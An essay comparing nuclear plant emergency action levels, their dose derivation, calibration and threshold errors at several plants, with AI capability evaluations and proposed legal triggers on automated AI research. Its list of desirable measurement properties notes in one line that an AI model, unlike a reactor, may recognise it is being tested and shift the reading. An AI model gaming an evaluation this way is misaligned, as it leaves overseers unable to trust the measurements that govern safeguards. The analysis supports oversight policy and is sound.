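# What nuclear emergency indicators have that AI capability evaluations lack

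## Emergency action levels and AI capability thresholds

An emergency action level (EAL) is a preset threshold at a US nuclear power plant. When a reading or event meets it, the operator must declare an emergency, which starts a response that the plant and surrounding authorities have already planned. An AI capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer's policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. Developers use capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to check whether it has reached such a level.

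Proposals for government triggers on AI, especially on the automation of AI research, would use capability evaluations roughly as reactor operators use instruments. Nuclear operators have used emergency thresholds since about 1980, so their scheme is a useful guide to what a measurement needs before a legal duty can depend on it.

Federal regulation requires nuclear power plants to have emergency action levels (EALs). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will not issue an operating licence for a power reactor without reasonable assurance that people can and will take adequate protective measures in a radiological emergency. It bases that finding on sixteen planning standards. According to NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), one of these requires a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels, and a companion rule requires the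 action levels to be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as on monitoring on and off the site. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines an EAL as a pre-determined, site-specific, observable trigger for placing a plant in an emergency class.

Plants build their schemes from NEI 99-01, generic guidance published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, the 2022 draft of Revision 7 of that guidance (Draft G), explains the whole structure. NEI (2024) lists, threshold by threshold, how the final Revision 7 differs from Revision 6.

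### Classes, initiating conditions and thresholds

There are four emergency classes. The "guide doses" in the table are the Environmental Protection Agency's Protective Action Guides, the radiation doses at which authorities consider sheltering or evacuating people.

| Class | State of the plant | Purpose of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be degrading, or a security threat has begun. No release that needs an offsite response. | Takes the first step of the response and brings operations staff to readiness. |
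| Alert | Substantial degradation of safety, actual or potential, or a security event that probably endangers lives on site. Any release stays at a small fraction of the guide doses. | Makes emergency staff available and gives offsite authorities current information. |
| Site Area Emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public, or hostile action against them. No doses above the guides beyond the site boundary. | Staffs the response centres, sends out monitoring teams and puts evacuation personnel at their stations. |
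| General Emergency | Substantial core damage, actual or imminent, with possible loss of containment, or loss of physical control of the plant to attackers. Doses may exceed the guides well beyond the site. | Starts the planned protective actions for the public. |

Declaring too high an emergency class can also do harm, because evacuations can themselves be harmful. NEI tries to balance this harm against the more obvious danger of underestimating an accident.

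An initiating condition is the event or plant state that calls for an emergency class, and the EAL is the threshold that shows the condition has occurred. For example, one initiating condition for an Unusual Event is an unplanned loss of water above irradiated fuel. Its EAL requires both an unplanned drop on the plant's listed level indicators and an unplanned rise on its listed radiation monitors. The EAL specifies "unplanned" because lifting the head off a reactor vessel during refuelling can also raise a nearby monitor's reading, even when the water is at the correct level.

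Each EAL also lists the operating modes in which it applies. When a reactor is open for refuelling, some barriers and safety systems are out of use, so operators classify events using a partly different set of thresholds than at full power.

NEI divides the thresholds into three kinds according to the evidence they use. Symptom-based EALs use quantities that plant instruments can measure over some range, such as core temperature, coolant level or the radioactivity of gas leaving the plant. Event-based EALs use occurrences such as an earthquake or a toxic gas release. Barrier-based EALs are a subset of the symptom-based ones and concern the three physical barriers between the fuel's radioactive products and the outside world: the cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system and the containment. Operators work out which barriers the plant has lost or potentially lost, and the combination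 determines the emergency class.

Barrier status can put a plant in a higher emergency class than its radiation readings would. A plant that has lost the cladding and the coolant system, and has potentially lost containment, is in a General Emergency. This holds even if a dose calculation at the same moment, allowing only for the containment's design leakage, points to a Site Area Emergency. NEI's reasons are that the containment already holds a large amount of radioactive material with energy available to drive it out, and that in a severe accident it may be difficult to predict whether the containment will hold. A plant can therefore declare a General Emergency before measuring any harm outside the fence. A trigger on automated AI research would presumably need to work the same way, since it is meant to come before the damage.

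NEI also sets requirements for writing a scheme. EALs must use objective criteria and observable values. The scheme must be technically complete and accurate, meaning it contains the information needed for a correct classification. It must suit its users, who at the start of an accident are control-room operators with other critical tasks and very little help. It must also cover several events happening at once and moves up or down between classes.

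A change in Revision 7 illustrates what "objective" means in practice. Under Revision 6, operators who had evacuated the control room during an accident had to decide whether they had re-established "control" of a key safety function within a set number of minutes. For a plant in its hot operating modes, Revision 7 replaces that judgment with specific conditions: the reactor is not shut down with an adequate margin, or the plant has lost or potentially lost its fuel cladding or coolant barrier. NEI said the new wording was more clearly defined and that operators would already be watching those indications.

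A basis document gives the reasoning for each threshold. Operators can consult it during an emergency, and plant staff can use it to explain a classification to outside authorities. It may clarify a threshold, but anything that would change the threshold's meaning has to go into the threshold itself or into a note beside it.

### From a rising reading to an Alert

Revision 7 has an Alert threshold based directly on readings from effluent monitors, the fixed instruments that measure radioactivity in gas or liquid leaving the plant. The threshold is met when any one of the listed monitors reads above a listed value for 15 minutes or longer. Engineers calculate that value in advance by working backwards from an offsite dose.

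If the reading on a plant's ventilation stack monitor rises and an alarm sounds in the control room, the procedure for that alarm may include a cue to consult the emergency classification procedure. NEI recommends such cues so that operators under stress don't have to rely on memory alone.

Operators next check whether the reading is real. Electronic noise, radio interference or a build-up of radioactivity inside the monitor can raise the reading without any release. NEI accepts only valid indications as grounds for a classification, and verification has to leave no doubt that the indicator is working. Operators might check the instrument channel, look for a response on a redundant or related instrument, or send someone to look. They also need to know whether gas is still flowing past the monitor, because the reading no longer counts if someone has already isolated the release path.

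The operators then check how long the reading has been above the listed value. If they don't know when the release began, Draft G tells them to assume that 15 minutes have already passed. They also check whether the plant has a dose assessment, a calculation of offsite dose from actual plant conditions and weather. If it does, NEI directs them to classify from that result instead of the monitor's listed value. Otherwise they use the listed value. Once the reading has exceeded it for the stated time, the initiating condition is met, and the Shift Manager promptly declares an Alert without further assessment. The regulatory time limit for declaring is also 15 minutes, and it runs at the same time as the threshold's 15 minutes. Meeting a Site Area Emergency threshold would raise the emergency class, but meeting a second Alert threshold would not, because thresholds are not added together.

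Planned work that pushes a reading over a threshold does not require a declaration, provided that the work goes as planned and the plant stays within its licence. A declaration is also not required if an operator corrects the condition before one is made. In NEI's example, a pressurised water reactor's backup feedwater fails to start after a shutdown. The plant briefly meets an Alert condition, but an operator starts the feedwater by hand, so no Alert has to be declared. NEI adds that the time limit is not a grace period for attempting repairs. Every class also has an EAL that lets the Shift Manager make a declaration on judgment when no listed threshold fits.

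Operators still have a fair amount of discretion under this scheme, but most of it is limited to specific decisions. They judge whether the instrument is working and whether the plant is behaving as planned, and they can declare an emergency even when no threshold has been met. They cannot dismiss a valid reading as unimportant if it stays above the threshold for the stated time in the relevant operating mode.

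### The standing of Revision 7

Draft G of the guidance has no effluent-monitor threshold for an Alert, and in March 2024 NRC staff asked NEI to restore the pre-calculated monitor readings for all three higher classes. Young (2024) objected in *NEI responses to the NRC staff comments on NEI 99-01, Revision 7* that a plant might declare one class from the monitor and then, minutes later, a different one from a dose assessment, which would confuse state and local authorities and reduce their trust in the plant. NEI offered to restore the readings for only the two highest classes. The final text also includes them for an Alert, with the rule that a dose assessment takes precedence when one is available.

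In September 2025, the NRC endorsed the final Revision 7, dated September 2024, in Regulatory Guide 1.101, Revision 7. NRC guidance on EALs began in 1979, and a joint document with the Federal Emergency Management Agency soon became the main standard for reviewing schemes. The industry then took over much of the drafting, with earlier versions in 1992, 2003, 2008 and 2012.

The NRC's endorsement is not binding, because a regulatory guide is not a regulation, and plants may use another method if they can justify it. A plant that wants to move to Revision 7 must still apply for a change to its licence, and the NRC reads these applications closely. Southern Nuclear's slides for a public meeting in January 2026 (SNC, 2026) record the NRC's complaint that the company's application did not clearly identify every variance from Revision 7 or sufficiently justify each one. The company proposed to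 supply a comparison matrix.

Questions about single criteria go through a separate frequently-asked-questions process, in which the NRC gives the answer. Young (2026), in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, asked whether operators of boiling water reactors could consider steam flow through the core, as well as water level, when judging whether a reactor that will not shut down still has adequate cooling. The NRC had not yet answered in June 2026. Many people outside the control room have therefore argued over a threshold's wording before it binds an operator.

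### Capability evaluations and time horizons

A capability evaluation is usually a set of scored tasks. To test whether a model can automate AI research, evaluators might have it repair a training program, speed up a piece of code or reproduce a published experiment. They connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and let it attempt each task, often several times. A program or a human grader scores the attempts. The result depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training used to bring out the model's best performance.

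A raw score of this kind is hard to interpret. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the number says little until someone knows how hard the tasks were. The time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR introduced in 2025, deals with this by expressing difficulty as human working time. Skilled people do the tasks first, and the evaluators record how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and the evaluators fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

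p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half. A horizon of one hour therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, and the model may well finish in minutes.

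The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the time horizon. For a success rate of 80%, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If h were 60 minutes and b were 0.6 (both invented values), the 80% horizon would be 2.3 halvings lower, at about 12 minutes, for the same model and data. A law that used a time horizon as its trigger would have to specify both the success rate and the tasks.

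### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Capability thresholds come mainly from documents that the developers write themselves, and the ones on AI research mostly describe an ability in words. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set the "High" level for self-improvement at a model that helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

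In nuclear terms, these thresholds are initiating conditions. They describe a situation that calls for action but lack an emergency action level (EAL), an observable value that determines whether the situation has occurred. This parallel is an inference, not the companies' own description. Developers set cut-off scores on individual tests, but people then weigh those scores with other evidence to judge whether a threshold has been reached. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", is a partial exception because one of its two criteria is numerical. It requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. However, this criterion measures the pace of a company's research and is not the result of a model test.

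The consequences under the 2025 texts were mostly internal. Anthropic had to apply a higher standard of safeguards if a model reached one of its thresholds, or if the company could not rule that out. The higher standard meant tighter security against theft of the model and, for some thresholds, stronger controls on its use. OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI's leadership decided after an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the baseline protections. That comes closest to a declaration, but it was a company's promise, and both companies have revised their policies more than once.

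No law due to be in force by December 2026 appears to require a declaration on the basis of a capability score alone. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers based on the computing power they use in training and, for its heavier duties, their revenue. It requires them to report certain safety incidents to the state, but a high test score does not count as one. The Act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's own threshold can gain some legal force, though the company still chooses where to set it.

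The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". Benchmarks are one permitted way to judge this, but the Act doesn't specify a score. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a measure of what went into the model. Notification also places the model in a regulatory category with continuing duties, which differs considerably from an emergency class with a response already prepared.

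A capability score that required a developer to declare an emergency would therefore be new. Nuclear practice suggests seven properties such a score should have, though the list is inferred and the NRC has no checklist in this form.

- Link to harm: the number corresponds to a consequence that people want to prevent, as a monitor's listed value corresponds to an offsite dose.
- Calibration and range: someone can check the instrument against a known standard, and it still reads accurately at the level where the threshold lies.
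- Margin for error: whoever sets the threshold knows how far a reading may be off, and has allowed for it.
- Independence from the tester: two competent teams measuring the same thing would get the same answer.
- Resistance to gaming: neither the system under test nor its owner can easily move the reading without changing the underlying condition. A reactor has no means of recognising that someone is measuring it, and an AI model may.
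- Continuity: the measurement is there when the condition arises, or soon enough afterwards for a response to help.
- Outside control: someone other than the party who bears the duty has a say over the threshold and can inspect the instrument.

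## What the threshold number says about harm

Engineers set a radiological EAL by working backwards from an offsite dose, so an operator who sees the listed reading has a rough estimate of how much radiation people nearby could receive.

The starting doses come from the EPA's Protective Action Guides, which are 1 to 5 rem for the early phase of an accident (a rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its effect on the body). NEI uses the lower end, a projected dose of 1 rem or 1,000 millirem (mrem), as the threshold for a General Emergency, 100 mrem for a Site Area Emergency, and 10 mrem for an Alert. The average American receives roughly 620 mrem a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans, so the Alert dose is about six days' worth of ordinary exposure.

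The guide dose of 1 rem reflects both an estimate of cancer risk and a judgment about when avoiding radiation is worth the disruption of evacuation. It does not mark the point at which injury begins. Much of the evidence linking radiation to cancer comes from people who received larger doses, notably survivors of the atomic bombings, and researchers extrapolate from them to estimate the risk at 1 rem. But radiation dose is a physical quantity that instruments can measure, and researchers have studied its effects for decades.

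Plants can trace how a change in the guides affects their thresholds because the derivation is explicit. In 2017 the EPA dropped a separate guide of 5 rem to the thyroid for evacuation and sheltering. NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* (2017) advised plants with thyroid doses in their thresholds to consider removing those doses if local authorities adopted the new guide. The NRC also recommended that plants compare their dose models with those of the authorities, so that both sides would understand any differences before an accident.

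### From a dose to a monitor reading

A monitor in a ventilation stack measures the radioactivity in each cubic metre of gas passing it. The dose to someone at the site boundary also depends on how fast the gas is flowing, how much the air dilutes it, which radioactive isotopes it contains and how long the person breathes it. Engineers have to assume these values in advance. In Draft G, NEI tells them to assume one hour of exposure and the same weather data and mix of isotopes for all three classes.

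The calculation, in simplified form, is

release rate = dose / (dispersion factor × dose factor × time)

The dispersion factor is the concentration of radioactivity in the air at the person's location divided by the plant's release rate. A small value means the air dilutes the release heavily. The dose factor is the dose per hour to someone standing in air that contains one curie (a unit of radioactivity) of the assumed mix per cubic metre.

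Suppose that at a hypothetical plant the dose is 1 rem, the dispersion factor is 1×10⁻⁵ s/m³, the dose factor is 300 rem·m³/(Ci·h) and the exposure lasts 1 hour. The product of the last three is 0.003, and dividing the dose by it gives a release rate of about 333 curies per second. If gas leaves the vent at 50 cubic metres per second, each cubic metre must contain 333 / 50, or about 6.7 curies. The General Emergency threshold for this monitor would be 6.7 Ci/m³, and the thresholds for the two lower classes would be a tenth and a hundredth of that.

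All three values depend on the assumed weather. The table repeats the calculation with ten times the dilution and with one tenth of it.

| Class | Dose in one hour | Threshold in poorly mixing air (1×10⁻⁴ s/m³) | Threshold in the assumed weather (1×10⁻⁵ s/m³) | Threshold in strongly mixing air (1×10⁻⁶ s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 mrem | 0.0067 Ci/m³ | 0.067 Ci/m³ | 0.67 Ci/m³ |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 mrem | 0.067 Ci/m³ | 0.67 Ci/m³ | 6.7 Ci/m³ |
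| General Emergency | 1,000 mrem | 0.67 Ci/m³ | 6.7 Ci/m³ | 67 Ci/m³ |

The dose thresholds for successive emergency classes differ by a factor of ten, so a tenfold error in the dispersion factor shifts the classification by exactly one class. In this example, even with a perfectly working monitor, a reading of 0.67 Ci/m³ could correspond to a General Emergency dose on a still night, a Site Area Emergency dose in the assumed weather, or an Alert dose on a day when the air mixes well.

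The correct threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the fuel released a mix that delivered twice the assumed dose per curie, the threshold would have to be half as high. If a fan failed and the flow through the vent fell to 25 cubic metres per second, each cubic metre would have to contain twice as much radioactivity to produce the same release, so the threshold would have to double.

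This is why Revision 7 gives precedence to a dose assessment based on actual conditions. NEI added a paragraph to the basis for each of the three monitor thresholds to explain that the dose projected during an event may be higher or lower than the dose engineers used to calculate the threshold reading.

Survey teams can also measure radiation outside the plant. The Alert threshold for a field survey is a dose rate above 10 milliroentgens per hour that they expect to last at least an hour, and the thresholds for the two higher classes are 100 and 1,000. (A milliroentgen is roughly equivalent to a millirem here.) The plant can then compare the dose it calculated from the stack reading with the radiation people beyond the fence are actually receiving.

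An instrument further from the harm can be the better trigger if it is quicker or more dependable. Some plants have monitors around their perimeter, nearer to the public than the stack monitor. NRC guidance leaves them out of the generic thresholds because many plants lack them, plants may not maintain them to the same standard as plant equipment, and the surroundings can affect their readings. Revision 7 also drops an Alert threshold that depended on laboratory analysis of liquid samples. NEI pointed out that staff would probably have to collect the samples in the field and take them to a laboratory, which could take several hours. Staff have only 15 minutes to assess an event. Both decisions favour the more distant instrument, which is possible only because engineers can calculate the dose from its reading.

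### Wrong thresholds at Vogtle and Calvert Cliffs

A plant can have a formula for its thresholds and still use the wrong numbers. The Vogtle plant in Georgia had badly wrong thresholds twice within a few years. In 2014, NRC inspectors reported that a calculation error had made its radiation thresholds for a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency sixty times too high. If the other assumptions had held and the plant had relied on the monitor alone, it would have waited for 60 rem in an hour before declaring an emergency meant to be declared at 1 rem.

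The second error began in October 2014 and lasted two years. According to NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2017), a letter to the plant's operator, someone transposed threshold values while entering them in the classification procedures. The values for two monitors, one on the plant vent and one on an exhaust line from the steam system, were wrong by a factor of 42. The NRC warned that the plant might declare an emergency too late, or might declare too high a class and recommend needless protective action. These two risks suggest that staff had swapped the two monitors' values, which would make one threshold 42 times too high and the other 42 times too low. A General Emergency threshold 42 times too low would correspond to about 24 mrem, not much more than the Alert dose.

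Southern Nuclear, the operator, accepted the error but argued that its other ways of classifying an accident would still have produced a timely and accurate declaration. The NRC disagreed. It concluded that the plant was unlikely to have a dose assessment within 15 minutes in a fast-moving release, because the extra emergency staff would not yet have arrived and Vogtle's dose software had no rapid mode. The plant therefore couldn't rely on dose assessment, the better method, to make up for a wrong number in the table.

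NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2017), a follow-up inspection report from October, describes the history of the mistake. The company's original calculations contained the correct values. NRC staff noticed the possible transposition while reviewing the company's application for a licence amendment. The company then counted eight earlier occasions when its own people had found the error or could have. On one occasion, a vendor identified the mistake, but the emergency planning staff did not recognise its importance or act on it.

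NRC (2014) reported that in October 2013 the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland fitted new radiation monitors to the main steam lines of Unit 2. The new monitors used different units of measurement, so staff had to recalculate the emergency thresholds, and they got them wrong. NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists errors in the Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency values. Five months later, while the plant was replacing the monitors on Unit 1, its staff questioned the Unit 2 calculations, and in April 2014 the owner, Exelon, confirmed that the thresholds were inaccurate.

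The error at Calvert Cliffs could have led the plant to declare an emergency too early. Exelon argued that this was less serious than declaring one too late and failing to evacuate people in time. The NRC found nothing new in the company's response to justify changing its rating of low to moderate safety significance, the same rating it gave the two errors at Vogtle. Its acting regional administrator said a premature declaration could have set off unnecessary responses.

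The NRC's own guidance, a 2017 FAQ, contains a similar slip. It sets the Alert condition at 10 mrem, but a note beneath it bases the Alert monitor reading on a dose of 1,000 mrem. A plant that followed the note would set its Alert threshold at the General Emergency level. A careful reader can tell the note is wrong because the FAQ also describes an Alert as 1% of the EPA guide.

A reviewer with the dose, the weather data and the isotope mix could find all of these mistakes by redoing the calculation, and show that the number in the procedure was 42 or 60 times off. Suppose that a law required an AI developer to declare an emergency when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours. A reviewer could catch a typing error in the statute, but no accepted calculation would settle a claim that the proper figure was 1 hour or 1,700 hours (about 42 times lower or higher).

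### What an AI score predicts

People who propose triggers on automated AI research worry mainly that AI could speed up AI development until developers and governments can no longer check new systems before the next ones arrive. A model that scores well on research tasks would cause this only if it also did useful work inside a company, that work sped up the company's research, and the research became too fast for the people overseeing it to keep up. Estimating dose from a stack reading requires a dispersion factor and a dose factor, and estimating harm from a test score would likewise require a conversion for each of these steps, but nobody has established any of them.

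Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on the middle of this chain. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Human staff still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

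Also in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress attributable to AI, although its other two figures were climbing steeply. This test excludes brief bursts of progress and gains from hiring more researchers or buying more chips. It is much closer to the feared outcome than a share of code is.

Simple arithmetic shows how these findings can all be true. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then

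overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the 26% of research that Claude leads used to take 26% of the company's research time, and Claude now did it instantly. Research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, or two thirds of it four times as fast. Similarly, if writing code took 30% of researchers' time (an invented figure) and AI did 80% of it instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.3 times as fast, because researchers would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and check the results.

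The formula is too crude to predict a company's real speed-up. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which would push the true figure up. It may also lead projects that nobody would otherwise have done, which would raise the index without making important research any faster. Nobody outside the company can tell how these effects balance, and Anthropic itself can work out how much of its progress AI caused only by estimating how fast it would have moved without AI. Neither can measure the effect directly, as a survey team can by measuring radiation outside a nuclear plant's fence.

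If a law had required an emergency declaration once the index showed AI leading 25% of research, Anthropic would have had to declare one in August 2026, even though its own best measure of acceleration showed no sustained doubling. The declaration might still have been sensible, because an index that rises from under 1% to 26% in six months could give warning well before the pace of research changes. A supporter of the law could fairly argue that a measure of harm already under way would come too late. But an early warning also needs a known relation to what it warns of. A nuclear plant's operators can set its Alert at 1% of the guide dose because they know what the full guide dose is. Nobody can yet say what fraction of a dangerous acceleration corresponds to 26% on the index.

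Evidence from ordinary software development points to the same gap. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The ratio can't be applied to an AI laboratory, because 180% is the top of a range and the study covered general software, but the study does show that a large change at one stage of a process can have a much smaller effect outside it.

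In biology, a more direct test is possible, because researchers can give people a model and see what they manage to do. AI models had scored well on written tests of biological knowledge, which raised the fear that they could help beginners carry out dangerous laboratory work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. One group used AI models and the internet, and the other used the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from roughly 0.7 to 2.6.

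That range is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how a model's test performance translates into what people can do with it, and it includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. It is also out of date, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem, because a curie of a given isotope delivers the same dose under the same conditions every year. A conversion factor for AI would have to be measured again as models, tools and users changed, and the models might change again before the trial was over.

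### Thresholds that rest on judgment

A defender of AI triggers can reply that many nuclear thresholds are not calculated from a dose formula either. An earthquake, a fire or a loss of electrical power can place a plant in an emergency class before any radiation escapes. Experts decided which conditions belong in which class, and they sometimes revise those decisions.

Under Revision 6, plants had to declare an Alert when radiation levels impeded access to equipment needed to run or shut down the plant. NEI kept the wording but lowered the condition to an Unusual Event in Revision 7, after reassessing its likely effects and the industry's experience with it. Revision 6 also required plants to declare an Unusual Event when a release exceeded twice their normal limits for an hour. Revision 7 drops this threshold because NEI considered the risk too low to justify an emergency declaration. A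 plant that switches from Revision 6 to Revision 7 will therefore treat a reading it once declared an emergency as routine work for its radiation protection staff.

The reply shows that a trigger doesn't need a formula like the one for effluent monitors. The nuclear industry calculates doses for only part of its scheme, so it would be unreasonable to demand that AI regulators calculate harm the way engineers calculate a dose.

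Nuclear experts can check their judgment against a dose scale, physics and measured releases. NEI used the dose scale to justify removing the threshold for small releases, arguing that the proper lower limit for a radiological emergency was the Alert dose of 10 mrem. The barrier thresholds are based on the physics of where radioactive material goes when cladding or piping fails. The scheme also uses measured releases, so if experts have misjudged a plant condition, a monitor or a survey team may still lead operators to the right emergency class. According to NRC guidance, in many of the accidents that plants must analyse for their licences, the amount of radioactivity released is a better guide to severity than the number of barriers challenged.

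Like the barrier thresholds, an AI trigger could be based on a condition inside the company instead of a score. For example, it might apply when AI systems design, run and approve training experiments without a person reviewing any of the steps. Experts could agree that losing human review is dangerous without knowing how much faster the research had become. But choosing the condition would still require a theory of how automated research goes wrong, and experts would have no record of past accidents or second measurement comparable to an offsite dose to test that theory against.

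## Calibration and usable range

A threshold calculated correctly from a dose is still unreliable if the monitor is inaccurate or can't display a reading that high. Plants address the first problem by calibrating their monitors against sources of known radioactivity. The second should be easier to avoid, because it only requires checking the top of the instrument's scale, but plants have still set thresholds above it.

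### From a known source to the installed monitor

The manufacturer does the hardest part of calibration before delivery. *Vendor Information that Supports Nuclear Power Plant Radiation Monitoring Systems* (2025), from the Electric Power Research Institute, describes the steps. In a type test, engineers run one or a few units of a design through a series of trials, and the results apply to every later unit of that design. In the primary calibration, they expose the detector to a known concentration of radioactivity in a sample chamber, duct or pipe and record its response. They usually do this with only one or two isotopes, then use solid sources that emit radiation at other energies to work out how the detector responds to the rest.

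The manufacturer then transfers the calibration from gas to a solid source, which is easier to handle. It places the source in front of the freshly calibrated detector and records the reading. Later detectors of the same model must give nearly the same reading from that source. The manufacturer also uses the calibrated detector to measure the solid sources it supplies to customers. Years later, plant staff can put their own source in front of the installed monitor and compare the reading with a value traceable to the original gas calibration.

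The source weakens as it decays, so staff have to correct that figure:

expected reading = original reading × 2^(−t/T)

where t is the time since the original reading and T is the half-life of the isotope. Caesium-137, which manufacturers use because it lasts, has a half-life of 30.17 years. If a source first gave 10,000 counts per minute, it should give about 7,950 after ten years. Staff who forgot the correction would conclude that the monitor had lost a fifth of its sensitivity. If they then adjusted it to read 10,000 again, it would overstate every release by about 26%.

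The source also has to sit in exactly the same position each time, because a small shift changes the reading. EPRI's *Lessons Learned from Issues Affecting Radiation Monitors* (2023) recommends labelled holders for each type of detector, with pictures in the procedure. Under one plant's schedule, in NRC's *Accident Monitoring Instrumentation Surveillance Requirements*, staff calibrate the radiation monitor inside the containment once per refuelling and check it every month.

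EPRI counted 15 NRC findings about radiation monitors at nuclear plants in roughly ten years, seven of them since 2020. Most involved improper calibration, or errors that affected EAL thresholds, dose assessments or advice on protecting the public. Many plants had lost the engineers who knew the monitors, and some had never settled which department was responsible for them.

### Requirements for accident monitors

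After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC set requirements for monitors that would keep working in a severe accident, and published them in NUREG-0737 in 1980. Regulatory Guide 1.97 gives criteria for the instruments operators use during and after an accident. EPRI lists the tests that follow from these documents for two kinds of monitor.

| Test | High-range containment monitor | High-range monitor for radioactive gas leaving the plant |
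|---|---|---|
| Range | Response is linear up to 1,000,000 roentgens per hour | Readings match at least three known gas concentrations, each at least 100 times the one below |
| Different isotopes | Response stays within 20% over most of the required range of energies | Readings hold for mixtures from fresh to ten days old |
| Overall accuracy | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 2 |
| Later units | At least one test in each factor of ten between 1 and 1,000 roentgens per hour | Checks with solid sources tied to the original gas calibration |

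A field of a million roentgens per hour would give a person a fatal dose within seconds, so no plant will create one to check a detector. NRC's *Proposed Guidance for Calibration and Surveillance Requirements to Meet Item II.F.1*, which summarises a 1982 memorandum, explains that calibrating the gas monitors on site would require staff to handle dangerous concentrations of gas. Releasing the gas afterwards could also breach the plant's own limits. The NRC therefore accepts a one-time calibration of a few production monitors, followed by checks with solid sources on site.

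Each containment detector only has to pass a test at 1,000 roentgens per hour, a thousandth of its top reading. For the rest of the scale, plants rely on tests of other units. That is reasonable as long as the units are alike, and EPRI says the primary calibration holds only while the geometry of the detector and its associated parts stays unchanged. The NRC likewise accepts routine checks at a single point for scintillation monitors, which detect radiation through flashes of light, because they are stable and the manufacturer has calibrated the design thoroughly.

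Even a well-calibrated monitor's readings depend on assumptions. According to the NRC, a detector's response typically varies by 15–20% with the energy of the radiation. Newer digital monitors also convert a count into a concentration using a built-in factor, which assumes a particular mix of isotopes. If engineers assumed a different mix when they calculated the EAL, they have to account for the difference.

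### Keeping a threshold on the scale

Plants install most of these monitors for purposes other than emergency classification, so the people who write the thresholds may know little about them. In Draft G, NEI advises these writers to confirm that each instrument's calibration is checked periodically, that the threshold lies within the calibrated range, and that no automatic function could interfere with the reading. For the final Revision 7, NEI expanded its section on instruments to reflect past inspection findings.

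When the dose calculation produces a value near or beyond the top of the monitor's scale, Draft G recommends a threshold low enough to be read accurately with some margin, for example 90% to 95% of the highest accurate reading. If the calculated value is more than about 110% of that reading, the plant may use another indicator instead of the monitor.

Suppose a monitor reads accurately up to 100 units. If the calculated threshold is 105, the plant could set it at 92 and declare slightly early. But if the calculated threshold for a General Emergency is 1,000, setting it at 92 would mean declaring one at about the Site Area Emergency dose.

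Draft G also tells plants not to use "off-scale high" as a threshold. A reading above the top of an instrument's range may indicate a very large release or a broken instrument, and operators may be unable to tell which.

NEI has replaced an indicator for lack of range at least once. Under Revision 6, one Site Area Emergency threshold for a shut-down pressurised water reactor depended on the water level in a coolant loop. Many plants measured this level with temporary instruments that could not read as low as the threshold or became unreliable near the bottom of their range. Young explained in 2024 that NEI would instead use a 30-minute loss of cooling flow. If the water level falls too far, the pump soon loses its water supply, and control room operators can see that the flow has stopped.

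### Three plants with unreadable thresholds

*Emergency Action Level Thresholds Outside the Range of Radiation Monitors* (NRC Information Notice 2013-01) warned the industry about three plants that had set thresholds their monitors could not read.

In 2005, the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin submitted a revised scheme to the NRC for approval. The scheme's Alert thresholds for several instruments, including the monitors for liquid waste and for gas leaving the plant, were at least ten times higher than the instruments could display. The plant operated with this scheme for about two years, during which a release could have reached the Alert level without either monitor showing the listed value.

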